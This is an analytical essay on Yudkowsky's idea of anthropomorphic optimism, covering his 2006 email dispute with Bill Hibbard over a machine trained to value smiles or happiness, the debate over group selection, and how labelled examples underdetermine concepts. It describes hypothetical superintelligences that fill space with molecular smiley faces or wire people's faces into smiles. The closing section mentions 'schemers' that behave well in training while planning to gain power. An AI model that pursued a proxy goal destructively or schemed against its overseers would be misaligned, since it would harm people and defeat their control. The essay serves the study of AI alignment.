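# Anthropomorphic optimism in AI design: would a superintelligence find the same classifications obviously wrong?

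## What is anthropomorphic optimism?

Anthropomorphic optimism is the mistake of predicting that a non-human process will produce the outcome one would have chosen. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher on the dangers of artificial intelligence, named it in a short essay, *Anthropomorphic Optimism*, on 4 August 2008. Most of the essay discusses biologists' predictions about animals, though Yudkowsky admits to a "fairly heavy subtext" about AI.

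Suppose a designer wants a machine to make people happy. Happiness is hard to measure, so she picks a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what she wants: smiles. She trains the machine on thousands of photographs, some labelled "smile" and some not, until it sorts new photographs just as she would. Then she sets it to bring about as many smiles as it can. A colleague asks whether it might cover every surface it can reach with tiny drawn faces, two dots and a curve each. The designer laughs. Surely no machine clever enough to do that would be stupid enough to count a drawing as a smile. (The example descends from Yudkowsky's dispute with the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who had proposed training machines to value human happiness.)

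Her answer assumes more than she has checked. The extension of a concept is the set of cases to which someone applies it, and her extension of "smile" agrees with the machine's on every photograph they have both sorted. None of those photographs showed a drawn face, so how the machine classifies one depends on its inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over others that fit its examples equally well. Better perception would not solve this. A machine could be superb at discrimination, such as telling a drawn face from a living one, and still be wrong in its designer's eyes about classification, which here means deciding whether either face falls under "smile". Even a superintelligence, a system that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks, might classify this way. Researchers use the term value loading for giving an AI the goals its designers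 intend, and by laughing, the designer is in effect claiming that this part of it will need no work.

Yudkowsky's essay offers an explanation of why the claim feels so safe, which relies on two more terms. A preference ordering is a ranking of possible outcomes from better to worse by the standards of one person or system. An optimiser is any process that searches among possibilities and selects those that score high on some criterion. Human planners, training algorithms and natural selection are all optimisers.

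Real problems have an enormous number of possible solutions, nearly all of them terrible. A tribe facing a food shortage could try hopping everywhere on one leg, or chewing off its own toes. Nobody proposes these ideas or has to argue against them, because a brain searches efficiently, going straight to options that rank high in its own preference ordering. The tribe might come up with "no couple has more than one child until the shortage is over", but nobody would think of having as many children as possible and then eating the girls, even though that would solve the same problem.

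Problems arise when a person tries to predict another optimiser. Their brain runs its usual search, which returns options that appeal to them, and they choose a forecast from those options. Any option not on the list seems to have been left out because it is absurd. But Yudkowsky points out that an option's low rank depends on the process doing the ranking, and a different process may rank the same option first. Using one's own brain as a model works tolerably well for predicting other people, because their brains are built alike, but there is no reason to expect it to work for something with a very different causal structure.

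J Thomas objected in the comments under the essay that humans facing scarcity did find the ugly solution. Historically, he wrote, they enslaved their neighbours and kept them from raising children. He thought Yudkowsky had overlooked this because he is a decent man, and had therefore "applied anthropomorphic optimism to human beings". Yudkowsky replied that he had never said no human would think of cannibalism, only that it would not occur to his reader and had not occurred to the biologists. "Human preferences" is therefore too broad a name for the preference ordering that influences the forecast, which is the forecaster's own and reflects their upbringing and century.

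### Foxes and flour beetles

The biologists were the early group selectionists, whom Yudkowsky had discussed at more length in an earlier essay, *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*. Before 1966, Vero Wynne-Edwards, Warder Allee, J. L. Brereton and others held that predators would limit their own breeding to avoid exhausting their prey. In their view, foxes that bred without limit would eat all the rabbits and starve. Groups of foxes that showed restraint would survive and colonize the emptied territories, so restraint would spread.

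A restrained fox leaves rabbits for everybody, including the cubs of unrestrained foxes, so restraint can spread only if its benefits go disproportionately to other restrained foxes. Yudkowsky, citing the biologist David Sloan Wilson, gives the condition as C/B < FST, where C is what an animal loses by its sacrifice, B is what the others gain, and FST is the average relatedness between an animal and the neighbours who benefit. If a restrained fox loses a tenth of what its neighbours gain, relatedness has to exceed 0.1.

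A simulation that Yudkowsky cites shows that altruism survives only under narrow conditions. Altruists and egoists coexist when altruism lowers fitness by 3%, groups made up wholly of altruists are twice as fit as wholly selfish ones, each group has 25 members, and migrants from other groups replace a fifth of the dead. If the group size doubles to 50, or the loss of fitness rises to 6%, selfishness takes over completely. He thought it implausible that real foxes met such conditions, and adds that predators in the field did not restrain themselves and their populations crashed.

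The biologist Michael Wade created conditions in the laboratory that rarely occur in nature, repeatedly selecting insect populations for low numbers of adults. Yudkowsky writes that "the adults adapted to cannibalize eggs and larvae, especially female larvae" instead of showing restraint.

In *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium*, Wade (1976) reports an experiment in which he selected among whole populations of the flour beetle *Tribolium castaneum* every 37 days. In one set he propagated the populations with the fewest adults, and in another those with the most. He also ran controls to see what selection among individuals would do by itself, and in these the number of adults fell from over 200 to near 50. Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues (2014), summarizing the experiment in *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*, report that after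 nine rounds of selection the populations selected for more adults averaged 178 and those selected for fewer averaged 20. They add that cannibalism was higher where Wade favoured small populations and lower where he favoured large ones.

So Yudkowsky leaves out half of the result. Selecting groups for large numbers prevented most of the collapse seen in the controls, and the selected beetles ate fewer of each other's young. "Adapted to cannibalize" is also a little strong, because both sets of beetles cannibalized and only the rate changed. Wade lists cannibalism as one of four traits that shifted, alongside fecundity, developmental time and body weight, and his abstract does not mention female larvae. The experiment differs from the fox example too, since Wade chose populations by counting adults on a fixed day, while the foxes were supposed to prosper according to whether their supply of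 rabbits lasted.

A larger problem is that the story makes Wade's experiments sound like evidence against group selection, when they are among the main evidence that it can work. Wade defined group selection as genetic change caused by the differential extinction or proliferation of populations, and his experiments produced such change. Lecture slides from the University of Utah cite his beetles as a case where group selection was stronger than mathematical models predicted, but also report that most biologists doubt its importance in nature. David Sloan Wilson has championed group selection for decades. His *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*, published by Prosocial World, cites a review by Charles Goodnight, a student of Wade's, which found that selection between groups was effective in every laboratory experiment conducted, even when selection within groups opposed it. Wilson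 also denies that the laboratory conditions were especially artificial, which is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's "nigh-impossible".

Yudkowsky anticipated some of this. In his longer essay, he mentions that group selection later revived in a different form, and in the comments he agrees that one can create it in a laboratory and observe the results. He says there that he is criticizing the "old-style" belief that animals will evolve large sacrifices for the group without any mechanism to enforce them. Another reader, in a comment titled *Are we really still beating up on group selectionism here, Eliezer?*, argued that the cannibal beetles prove group selection, since small populations spare their food supply no matter how they stay small. Someone replied on Yudkowsky's behalf with the same distinction.

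That verdict seems about right. The account is a lopsided history of Wade's work, but it still illustrates the fallacy, because cannibalism could satisfy the criterion "few adults" and people picturing the outcome had thought of birth control. Wilson's favourite experiment arguably makes the point better. William Muir, an animal breeder at Purdue University, wanted hens that laid more eggs. Breeding from the best layer in each cage, which looks like the obvious method, lowered egg production because the top hens had outlaid their cagemates by attacking them. After six generations, the hens in Muir's flock were plucking and killing one another. Breeding from the best cages instead raised production by 160% over the same span, as a kindly person would have hoped. A forecaster who had learned only to expect the ugly outcome would have got this second result wrong, and would have done better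 to ask what each criterion rewarded.

### The open and the disguised form

The fallacy is easy to spot when someone states it openly, as when a biologist says that evolution will make predators restrain their breeding because he would design them that way. Yudkowsky says that he occasionally sees this open form in AI, but that pointing it out achieves little. People who are told that an AI will not necessarily work as they do usually argue that any AI would have to reason their way, rather than withdraw their conclusion and start again.

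In this disguised form, people keep the conclusion and add new premises to support it. Yudkowsky thinks group selection was such a premise. In his account, the biologists began with a picture of nature in balance, looked for a mechanism that would produce it, and stopped looking once they had one. Had they started from the mechanism and asked what it would favour, he thinks they would have thought of eating other animals' young long before restraint. He blames a habit that evolved for persuading people, though arguments can't persuade natural selection. Our ancestors did well by convincing the tribe that its interests required what they themselves wanted, and they were most convincing when they believed it.

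The diagnosis is plausible, but the support for it is thin. Yudkowsky infers what the biologists were thinking from how their theory turned out, and quotes no letter or notebook. Two readers questioned the evolutionary part in the comments. One doubted that sincere believers are usually more persuasive. The other, Michael Vassar, thought research on deception had fairly soundly refuted the idea, since most people detect lies at about chance level.

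Calling an argument disguised anthropomorphism does not refute it, even if the person making it started from the conclusion. One reader of the longer essay observed that mathematicians often feel that a result is true and work backwards to a proof, and nobody holds it against them. Another replied that a valid proof stays valid whatever else turns out to be true, but an argument about the world can always omit a fact that would refute it, so someone who starts with the conclusion will probably find a convincing argument whether or not the conclusion is true. Still, Yudkowsky grants in the same essay that even an answer suggested by a lunatic should in principle get a fair hearing. If the designer says that her machine will reject drawn faces because it learned "smile" from human labels, she has given a reason about how the machine works, and somebody has to check whether it is a good one.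 When an alarmed commenter asked how anyone could overcome a bias that affects everybody, Yudkowsky replied that "somehow, bridges stay up": engineers have methods that yield precise predictions, which do not depend on what the engineer would like.

### The pebble sorters

The tribe and the foxes show how someone can fail to think of an option. The designer's case is slightly different because her colleague has just described the drawn faces to her, and she is as sure as before. *Sorting Pebbles into Correct Heaps*, a parable Yudkowsky published six days after naming the fallacy, fits her case more closely.

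"Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps" describes a species that cares most about sorting pebbles into heaps of the correct size. Heaps of 7, 13, 23 and 29 are correct, and a heap of 8 is plainly wrong. No pebble sorter can say why, and larger heaps are disputed. A revered leader once declared 91 correct, and it took centuries for educated opinion to turn against him. Two countries fought a nuclear war over whether a heap of 1957 was correct. The war ended when a philosopher set a heap of 19 beside a heap of 103, which persuaded the other side to give way.

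The reader sees that a correct heap is one with a prime number of pebbles, but the Pebblesorters do not. Heaps of 91 and 1957 are incorrect because 91 is 7 times 13 and 1957 is 19 times 103. Their intuitions track a real mathematical property, and they have made progress in applying it.

Now the pebble sorters are about to build self-improving AI. A few sceptics warn that it might favour heaps of 8, but most pebble sorters find this too silly to discuss. They think a planet-sized mind would immediately see which heaps are correct, and a mind that built heaps of 8 would be too stupid to be dangerous. They expect that even a machine built to make heaps of 91 would notice the error as it grew smarter and rewrite its own goal. As evidence, they point out that their nearest animal relatives make heaps of 2 or 3 and occasionally a mistaken 9, that fish make none, and that richer and better educated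 civilisations have always converged on better heaps.

All of that evidence comes from pebble sorters and creatures like them, who already care about prime heaps. Intelligence helps them build better heaps because it helps them get what they care about. This isn't evidence that it would do the same for a mind that never cared about prime heaps. Such a mind would presumably work out the rule about primes faster than the pebble sorters did, but would have no more reason to build heaps of 13 than the reader does. To the pebble sorters, "that heap is wrong" and "any intelligent being would avoid that heap" feel like the same observation. When the designer calls the drawn face stupid, she may be making the same mistake, treating an option she ranks low by her own values as one that only an unintelligent mind would choose.

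Yudkowsky's parable of the pebble sorters can show only that such a mistake is possible. Experiments would have to measure how often real people misjudge real optimisers in this way. The parable also differs from the designer's case in two ways. Yudkowsky wrote it so that readers see the pebble sorters' standard from outside and can tell that it is parochial, but nobody has that view of the human concept of a smile. The pebble sorters also "throw together lots of algorithms at random", whereas the designer gave her machine thousands of examples of what she meant.

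In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky (2008) finds a disguised form of anthropomorphic optimism in his own AI plans from around 2000. As objections came in, he kept finding new justifications for the same plan. In 2002 he wrote a long paper on general intelligence, believing he had left human-like designs behind. A reader, Emil Gilliam, pointed out that Yudkowsky's picture of AI looked a lot like his picture of the human mind. Yudkowsky answered that a completely alien design would be too hard for human engineers to build, an excuse he says he has heard many times since.

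By his account, an unfinished science fiction story changed his mind. The plot needed a device that forced certain outcomes by a physical effect, without any thinking. Until then he had treated human intelligence and natural selection as opposites. Comparing them with the device, he saw that all three narrowed the future to a small set of the possible outcomes. The word "goal" had misled him because it suggests a being that wants things, and one can imagine reasoning with such a being or expect it to realise that its goals are not what the programmers meant. An optimiser with a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number for the system to maximise, steers towards whatever outcomes score highly. He looked again at a goal system he had designed in 1997 and concluded that it would have wiped out humanity to no purpose, a flaw he had missed for six years. It would have turned everything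 in its reach into generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

Yudkowsky is writing from memory and warns that he is unsure of the order of events. One commenter who remembered the period placed the change about a year earlier. Another, Roko, disputed the lesson. He wrote that many things worth calling minds, including his own, do not maximise a utility function, and that the ease of describing such maximisers mathematically is no reason to build one. Yudkowsky agreed that humans are not utility maximisers but stood by his insight. Roko's point still limits how widely the warning applies, because the picture of a machine steering blindly towards drawn faces depends on many assumptions about what kind of machine it is.

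## What did Hibbard and Yudkowsky disagree about?

The drawn faces come from Yudkowsky's dispute with Bill Hibbard, who worked at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Hibbard had in mind a machine that would learn by reinforcement, repeating behaviour that was rewarded and dropping behaviour that was punished. He described it in a column for *Computer Graphics* that summarised a book he was drafting. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) expected people to build intelligent machines within about a hundred years, and he wanted those machines to love everyone.

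Hibbard began by rejecting Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, science fiction rules that forbid robots to harm people. He argued that laws are always ambiguous, and he worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes" in them. He preferred to give machines emotions, by which he meant the values that reinforce learning, as hunger and pain do in animals. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then "hard-wire the result of this learning" into a more intelligent machine as its innate values, so that human happiness rewarded it and unhappiness punished it. It would also learn to predict people's future happiness and treat its predictions as values, perhaps along with measures of health and wealth.

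Hibbard looked for ways the plan could go wrong. A machine that maximised average happiness might gain from the deaths of unhappy people, so he advised against reducing its values to a single number. He suggested a mother's love as a model instead, because she puts her energy into whichever child needs it. He also thought it dangerous to make machines want our company, since we may prefer to be alone. But he gave no similar warning about the recognizer, the part that decides what counts as happiness, where a clever machine could also look for loopholes.

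### The smiley faces

Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, was writing a chapter on AI for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. In June 2006 he asked several mailing lists for comments on a draft. The draft quoted Hibbard's column as an example of technical failure, alongside a story about a US Army neural network that had learned to classify photographs of tanks by the wrong feature.

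Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, quotes the passage from Yudkowsky's draft that annoyed him. Yudkowsky asked whether the network would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same class as a smiling human face. If a superintelligence had such code wired into it, he asked, "would the galaxy end up tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces?" A machine that counts drawings as smiles and is built to maximize smiles can get far more of them from the same amount of matter by making molecule-sized drawings than by making people happy. The draft posed this as a question, but Yudkowsky's emails make clear that he expected the plan to destroy the world if anyone carried it out.

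In an email of 5 June headed *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) objected that he had never proposed using the Army's kind of neural network, and he asked Yudkowsky to criticize his newer design instead. His main complaint was that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, engineers could build recognition of human expressions that would "exceed the recognition accuracy of current humans". Tiny drawings of faces would certainly not fool it, he wrote, and Yudkowsky should not assume an implementation so poor that it failed at distinctions people find trivial.

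On his reply page, Hibbard also argued that Yudkowsky's scenario rests on contradictory assumptions, since the machine must be intelligent enough to take control of a galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley face from a human one. He attributed them to a "preference for drama over reason" and added that even a simple neural network can be trained to tell the two kinds of face apart.

### Yudkowsky's answer

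Yudkowsky (2006), replying on 6 June under the same heading, thought the first argument amounted to saying that the machine would know what we really meant. He wrote that AI researchers tend to "measure 'stupidity' by distance from the center of our own optimization criterion", so an option far from what they want looks to them like a failure of intelligence. He had made this mistake for some years, and two years later he named it anthropomorphic optimism. He argued that a network the size of a galaxy would have learned the same wrong lesson from the Army's photographs, and that the result looks foolish only to someone who knows what the programmers wanted.

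He also explained why training would not correct the error in time. While the machine is young it can't make molecular faces, so nobody tells it that they are not smiles. Once it is superintelligent it can make so many that they far outweigh the frowns of horrified people. The argument assumes that the machine grows from harmless to unstoppable without a stage at which it makes a few drawn faces and someone notices. Yudkowsky doesn't defend that assumption in the email.

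The complaint about poor implementation irritated Yudkowsky more. Hibbard had not specified an algorithm, so he could answer any criticism by saying that his algorithm would be better. Yudkowsky wrote that, by that standard, he could claim that Friendly AI (his name for AI that reliably benefits humanity) requires only a computer program, and leave the choice of program as an implementation issue. He would have liked to criticize AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, because its exact definition rules out that reply, but explaining it would have taken too much space.

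Yudkowsky has a point, but the vagueness also weakens his own case, because without an algorithm nobody can work out that the machine *will* count drawings as smiles. Hibbard raised this objection in his next email and asked Yudkowsky either to demonstrate a general problem with reinforcement learning or to use a stronger example. Yudkowsky insisted that the problem was general.

Yudkowsky (2006) made his clearest attempt to show this on 12 June, in his second email of that title. He granted that a superintelligence could tell a molecular smiley face from a human smile. Almost any program could do so, since two pictures that differ in a single pixel are different strings of ones and zeros, and checking for that is trivial. But he worried that the machine might not then classify them as its designers hoped.

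Yudkowsky invented a small set of training examples, with three smiles marked as positive and six dogs, three cats, two boats and a car marked as negative. The machine later becomes more capable and encounters new things, including two more human smiles, three smiley faces, some galaxies and some nanofactories (imagined factories that build things molecule by molecule). One way of sorting these counts only the two human smiles as positive, while another also counts the smiley faces. Both agree with every training example. Nothing in the new pictures shows which one the designer wanted, and more computing power doesn't reveal it, so the machine must already have that information. If it sorted the old examples by a different method from hers, it may sort the new ones differently too.

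The charge of contradiction therefore fails, because the machine can tell a drawing from a face and still count both, much as a stamp collector can tell two stamps apart and want both. Hibbard (2006) accepted part of this in his last email of the exchange, sent on 15 June. Yudkowsky had suggested he write that the machine would classify people as humans do, not that it would "recognize" them as accurately as a human does, because "recognize" makes the right answer sound like a feature of the data. Hibbard agreed that the new wording was better. Yet he ended the same email by complaining again about a system that rules the world but can't distinguish a smiley face from a human, so it's doubtful how much he thought he had conceded.

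Yudkowsky's example shows that two classifications can fit the same data, but not which of them a real learner would pick. His choice of data also made his point easier to make, because none of the negative examples looked like a face. In a later version he replaced the dogs with frowns, so that the learner at least had to separate one expression from another. A designer could also add drawn faces marked "not a smile", and Hibbard's remark about training simple networks suggests that he had something like this in mind. That would probably deal with drawn faces, but Yudkowsky's worry would still apply to anything else the designer had failed to think of, such as a very realistic tiny sculpture.

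### Training by agreement

Hibbard wanted Yudkowsky to judge him by a newer design, which he proposed in *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* (2004). It has two sets of learning processes. The first would learn to recognize humans and their happiness, with human agreement as its reward. The second would learn how to act in the world, with human happiness as its reward, and would rely on the first set to recognize when people were happy. The recognizer would keep learning in this design, whereas in the 2001 plan engineers train it once and then freeze it.

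Hibbard thought it safer for the recognizer to keep learning because the world keeps changing, especially once intelligent machines are changing it. In the emails he imagined people who would be happier if they could evolve into other physical forms. A frozen recognizer might no longer count them as human after the change, but one that kept learning could still recognize them. He also compared the design to people, who are rewarded by one another's expressions and keep learning to read them all their lives.

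The newer design seems to answer one of Yudkowsky's objections. If the recognizer keeps consulting people, they have a chance to tell it that a drawn face doesn't count when the first one appears. But Yudkowsky saw "no relevant difference" between the two proposals. On 12 June he explained that the machine would now have to distinguish real agreement from an imitation, just as it had to distinguish a real smile from a drawn one in the old plan. Instead of tiny faces, he imagined tiny molecular speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!". The designer will feel sure, for the same reason as before, that no intelligent machine would mistake these for a person agreeing.

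The wording of the 2004 paper makes the problem a little worse. Agreement is to come from "the currently recognized set of humans", so the recognizer determines who counts as human, and those humans then train the recognizer. If it ever mistakes something that always agrees with it for a human, that thing's agreement will influence its later training. Neither man mentions this in the emails.

Hibbard gave a better answer on 15 June than his complaint about poor implementation. He wrote that people could not understand each other unless they agreed about what falls under a word. Some cases are ambiguous, he said, and no machine will match every person on those. But hardly anyone would call a molecular smiley face a human being, and a sufficiently intelligent machine will learn to classify as people do "if its reinforcement value for learning classifications is to agree with humans". Besides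 calling the mistake stupid, Hibbard now had a reason why the machine would not make it, which was that its designers would reward it for agreeing with us.

The condition at the end of his sentence matters, though. Intelligence may be enough to find out what people agree on, but making the machine *use* that agreement takes a reward. The designers have to build that reward out of something the machine can detect, and the little speakers could produce the same signal. Hibbard could reply that people also agree about what counts as agreement, and that they would reject the speakers, but this only helps if the machine has already learned to follow that judgement.

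Hibbard also argued from the human case. He believed that human brains work by reinforcement learning, and since humans reach a consensus about classifications, he inferred that a superintelligence working the same way would share that consensus. In his view, if Yudkowsky thought reinforcement learning could not produce intelligence at all, then a machine built on it would be no threat, and Yudkowsky should argue for that openly. This leaves out the possibility that reinforcement learning is enough for intelligence but not for human categories. One way this could happen appears in Hibbard's own 2004 paper, where he cites the researcher Eric Baum for the view that evolution gave human brains prior biases about the world, which make their learning efficient. People may agree so readily partly because they start with the same biases. Hibbard expected engineers to build suitable biases into machines,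 and he gives vision and language as examples, but he doesn't discuss what biases a machine would need to see happiness as we do.

Yudkowsky answered the story about people changing form more bluntly. He thought Hibbard was using his own brain to predict what the superintelligence would do, when he should have been asking how to get the necessary information into it. This is a fair description of the story, but less so of the argument from consensus, which Hibbard made three days later. His website lists no answer to that argument.

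### The two fallacies

Yudkowsky returned to the exchange in August 2008, soon after his essays on the foxes and the pebble sorters. In *Magical Categories*, he finds two errors in Hibbard's sentence about distinctions that are trivial to humans.

The first is to underestimate how complicated a concept is when people developed it for the sake of something they value. The boundary of such a concept depends on many of their values, and they may have to do some moral reasoning on the spot to decide whether a new kind of case falls inside it. They don't notice this reasoning, so it just seems obvious to them that a drawn face is not a smile. Yudkowsky points out that the obvious answer changes with the task. Someone sorting artworks would probably say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, even though she is only paint. Hibbard rejects the molecular face because he is thinking about what he wants a superintelligence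 to make, and the photographs did not show that purpose.

His other example is Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose life support became the subject of a long public fight. A machine trained on pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could sort them perfectly and still have no way to decide whether switching off Schiavo's life support was murder. Ancient Greece had no brain-damaged patients on life support, so the people labelling the pictures never had to think about such a case, and their labels don't show how they would have judged it. Yudkowsky concludes that some of what we mean by a concept can't be recovered from examples, however clever the learner, because we had not worked it out when we labelled them.

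The second error is anthropomorphic optimism. Hibbard expects a superintelligence not to count molecular faces as smiles because doing so ranks very low in his own preference ordering. Yudkowsky compares him to the pebble sorters.

The two errors often occur together, but a designer can make either without the other. She might know that "smile" is a complicated concept and still trust a superintelligence to get it right, because getting it wrong would be stupid. Or she might not expect an alien mind to share her judgment, but still think a few thousand photographs are enough to teach it "smile", because the idea seems simple. If she has underestimated the concept's complexity, she can give the machine much more information about what people care about. To correct her misplaced trust, she has to stop predicting what the machine will do from what seems absurd to her.

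Hibbard's early replies fit the second error well. He wrote that the machine will "certainly" not be fooled, and he called the alternative unintelligent without describing what in the machine would prevent it. His last email fits the error less well, because there he names what is supposed to prevent it. *Magical Categories* does not mention the argument from consensus. It gives the 2004 design a few lines near the end, where Yudkowsky predicts that even if the design worked, the machine would fill space with things resembling programmers who say "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms, which are easy to make. He links to the correspondence and tells readers that they have already had the important parts.

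Yudkowsky also overstates the standing of Hibbard's original proposal. In both the essay and the emails, he stresses that it came from a peer-reviewed journal. He says this is why he singled Hibbard out, since his editors had asked him to quote specific people and he did not want to hold anyone to a hasty email. But Hibbard calls the article a column and mentions his earlier column on visualization problems, and the web address in Yudkowsky's own reference places it under newsletters. This doesn't affect whether the plan would work, but it does make it a little harsh to treat a few sentences from a short column as a finished design.

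### Wrong boundary or wrong target

Near the end of the essay, Yudkowsky supposes that Hibbard gets everything he asked for, and the machine's concept of a smile covers exactly the human facial expressions that Hibbard would call smiles. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing its programmers, so the design seems to work. Yudkowsky writes that once the machine is strong enough, it would tear off someone's face, fix it with wires so that it always smiles, and then make copies of it.

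The machine that makes the wired faces classifies smiles correctly, but its designers gave it the wrong target, because a smile is only a proxy for the happiness they wanted. The machine that makes the molecular faces has drawn the boundary of "smile" in the wrong place. People in the debate often confuse these two errors, perhaps because both end with a galaxy full of smiles.

Hibbard's two best-known replies address only where the classifier draws its boundary. If recognition did exceed human accuracy, in the sense of classifying as people do, there would be no molecular faces. But the wired faces would be as likely as ever, since a more accurate smile detector still detects smiles. Hibbard's charge of contradiction doesn't apply to the wired faces either, because that outcome doesn't require the machine to confuse one thing with another.

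Hibbard had always described the goal as happiness, with faces, voices and body language as the evidence for it. In the 2004 paper, he advised designers to weight long-term happiness heavily, so that machines do not chase immediate pleasure that leads to misery later, and to weight unhappiness more than happiness. He also suggested that machines keep counting people after their deaths at the maximum level of unhappiness, so that a machine gains nothing by killing them. In his second email, he asked Yudkowsky to use a scenario with these features, in which the machine would also model what makes each person happy over the long run. Yudkowsky called this "rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic".

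Hibbard's safeguards deserve more credit than Yudkowsky gave them. A machine that cared about people's long-term happiness, and understood people well, would have no reason to wire anyone's face into a smile, since the person would be in agony or dead. But this only works if the machine judges happiness by something better than facial expressions. Otherwise it will count a permanently smiling face as a permanently happy person, whatever weight the designers give to the long term. So the safeguards help with the wrong target only by relying on a harder concept, "happiness" in place of "smile", which the machine must then classify correctly. Yudkowsky was right that the safeguards were not germane to his criticism about molecular faces, the case he had put to Hibbard in emails in 2006. Those emails do not mention the wired faces.

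### Later versions

Yudkowsky returned to the case in a conference paper, *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011). He argues that Friendly AI is a solvable problem but not a simple one, and he recommends "detailed learning of and inheritance from human values" as a basis for further refinement. He and Hibbard therefore agreed that a machine should learn its values from people, but they disagreed about how much it would have to learn and whether rewarding it for signs of human happiness could teach it those values.

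The paper cites the 2001 column and one of the emails, but not the 2004 design. In a longer version, Yudkowsky describes Hibbard's machine as having a utility function of "smiles". This shortens the argument but is somewhat inaccurate, because Hibbard had proposed happiness, and the two disagreed about whether the machine would end up with smiles instead. The longer version also has the clearest statement of the 2006 remark about stupidity. Yudkowsky writes that to call an option stupid is to treat its low rank in one's own preferences as a property of the option itself.

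He told the story again in a 2015 answer for Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?*, this time emphasizing the early period. The machine makes people smile, everything looks fine, and its designers take this as experimental confirmation of their method. It would be very weak evidence, because a machine whose goal was human happiness and one whose goal was any sort of smile would behave alike as long as making people happy was the easiest way to get smiles.

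Yudkowsky wrote in 2011 that, as far as he knew, Hibbard had still not abandoned his proposal. Whether that is fair depends on which proposal Yudkowsky meant. Hibbard had repudiated hard-wired recognition in his second email of June 2006, and in his last, on 15 June, he said he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from the 2001 column. He thought his newer ideas were more likely to produce a friendly machine, which was about the most he could claim, since he did not believe anyone could prove that a machine would stay friendly for ever. But he kept long-term human happiness as the basic value and human agreement as the teacher, so Yudkowsky, who saw no relevant difference between the two designs, thought Hibbard was still making the same mistake.

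In a later book, published online, Hibbard (2014) warned that safety constraints on competing systems may be difficult to enforce. Yudkowsky had complained in 2006 that Hibbard seemed to regard Friendly AI as a fairly easy theoretical problem whose main difficulty was political. The warning about enforcement is political and isn't evidence either way on whether Hibbard had changed his mind about the faces.

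## Do labelled examples settle what counts as a smile?

Yudkowsky conceded to Hibbard that almost any program could tell a drawn face from a living one, but that ability doesn't determine which of them counts as a smile. A black-and-white picture 256 pixels on a side is a string of 65,536 ones and zeros, and Yudkowsky notes in *Magical Categories* that there is no 65,537th bit marking the picture as positive. A picture is a positive example only of a particular concept, so the same drawing of a grin can be a positive example for someone collecting drawings and a negative one for someone collecting living faces.

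In Yudkowsky's invented example of smiles, cats and galaxies, a classification that accepts molecular smiley faces as smiles fits the labels as well as one that rejects them. He writes that which one the machine adopts depends on how it generalises, and which one is correct depends on what the designer wants.

### Counting the concepts

A small example shows how much the labels leave open. Suppose a learner registers only whether a face's mouth turns up, whether its teeth show, and whether it is living or drawn. These three yes/no attributes make 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of face. A concept either includes or excludes each kind, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible concepts.

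The designer labels five of the eight kinds. She goes through all four kinds of living face, marking the two with upturned mouths as smiles and the other two as not. She also marks one kind of drawing, with a downturned mouth and no teeth, as not a smile. Each label rules out half of the concepts that remain, so the 256 shrink to 128, 64, 32, 16 and finally 8. All eight survivors agree with every label she gave. On the three kinds of drawing she never labelled, they give every possible combination of answers:

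| Surviving concept of "smile" | Drawn, mouth up, teeth | Drawn, mouth up, no teeth | Drawn, mouth down, teeth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living with mouth up; drawn with mouth up or teeth | yes | yes | yes |
| Mouth up | yes | yes | no |
| Living with mouth up; drawn with teeth | yes | no | yes |
| Mouth up, unless drawn without teeth | yes | no | no |
| Living with mouth up; drawn with mouth up or teeth but not both | no | yes | yes |
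| Mouth up, unless drawn with teeth | no | yes | no |
| Living with mouth up; drawn with mouth down and teeth | no | no | yes |
| Living with mouth up | no | no | no |

Every column has four yeses and four noes. This would be true whichever five kinds she had labelled, because for each unseen kind, every surviving concept can be paired with another that differs from it only on that kind. A learner that gave all the surviving concepts equal weight would still be at fifty-fifty on every kind it had not seen, however many labels it memorised.

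The same holds for real pictures, with larger numbers. There are 2^65,536 possible black-and-white images of 65,536 pixels, a 19,729-digit number, and 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts, or ways to divide those images into smiles and non-smiles. Each of a million labels would halve the number of remaining concepts, but for any unlabelled image, half of those left would still count it as a smile and half would not. Yudkowsky points out that without an inductive bias, a learner would have to see every possible image before it could single out one concept. He concludes that learning from labelled examples is "almost entirely a matter of inductive bias".

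In the small example, a bias towards simple rules can lead the learner to the wrong rule or the right one, depending on the labels. Suppose the learner prefers whichever surviving rule mentions the fewest attributes. With the original five labels, it chooses "mouth up" and counts the drawn smile, as the designer's colleague feared. The designer then adds a sixth label, saying that a drawn face with an upturned mouth and no teeth is not a smile. That eliminates "mouth up", and the simplest rule left is "living with mouth up", which is the rule the designer had in mind. It also rejects the toothy drawings, which nobody has labelled. A learner without a bias would learn nothing about those drawings from the sixth label.

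### What counting leaves out

Only one of the eight surviving concepts matches the designer's on every drawing, but this doesn't show that the machine will probably learn a wrong one, because that inference assumes equal weights, which no practical learner uses. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) argues against reasoning of this form. It responds to a report by Joe Carlsmith, a researcher on AI risk, about "schemers", systems that behave well in training while planning to gain power later. According to the argument it criticises, a great many goals would lead a system to scheme, and only rather specific goals would make it behave well without scheming, so other things equal we should expect training to produce a schemer.

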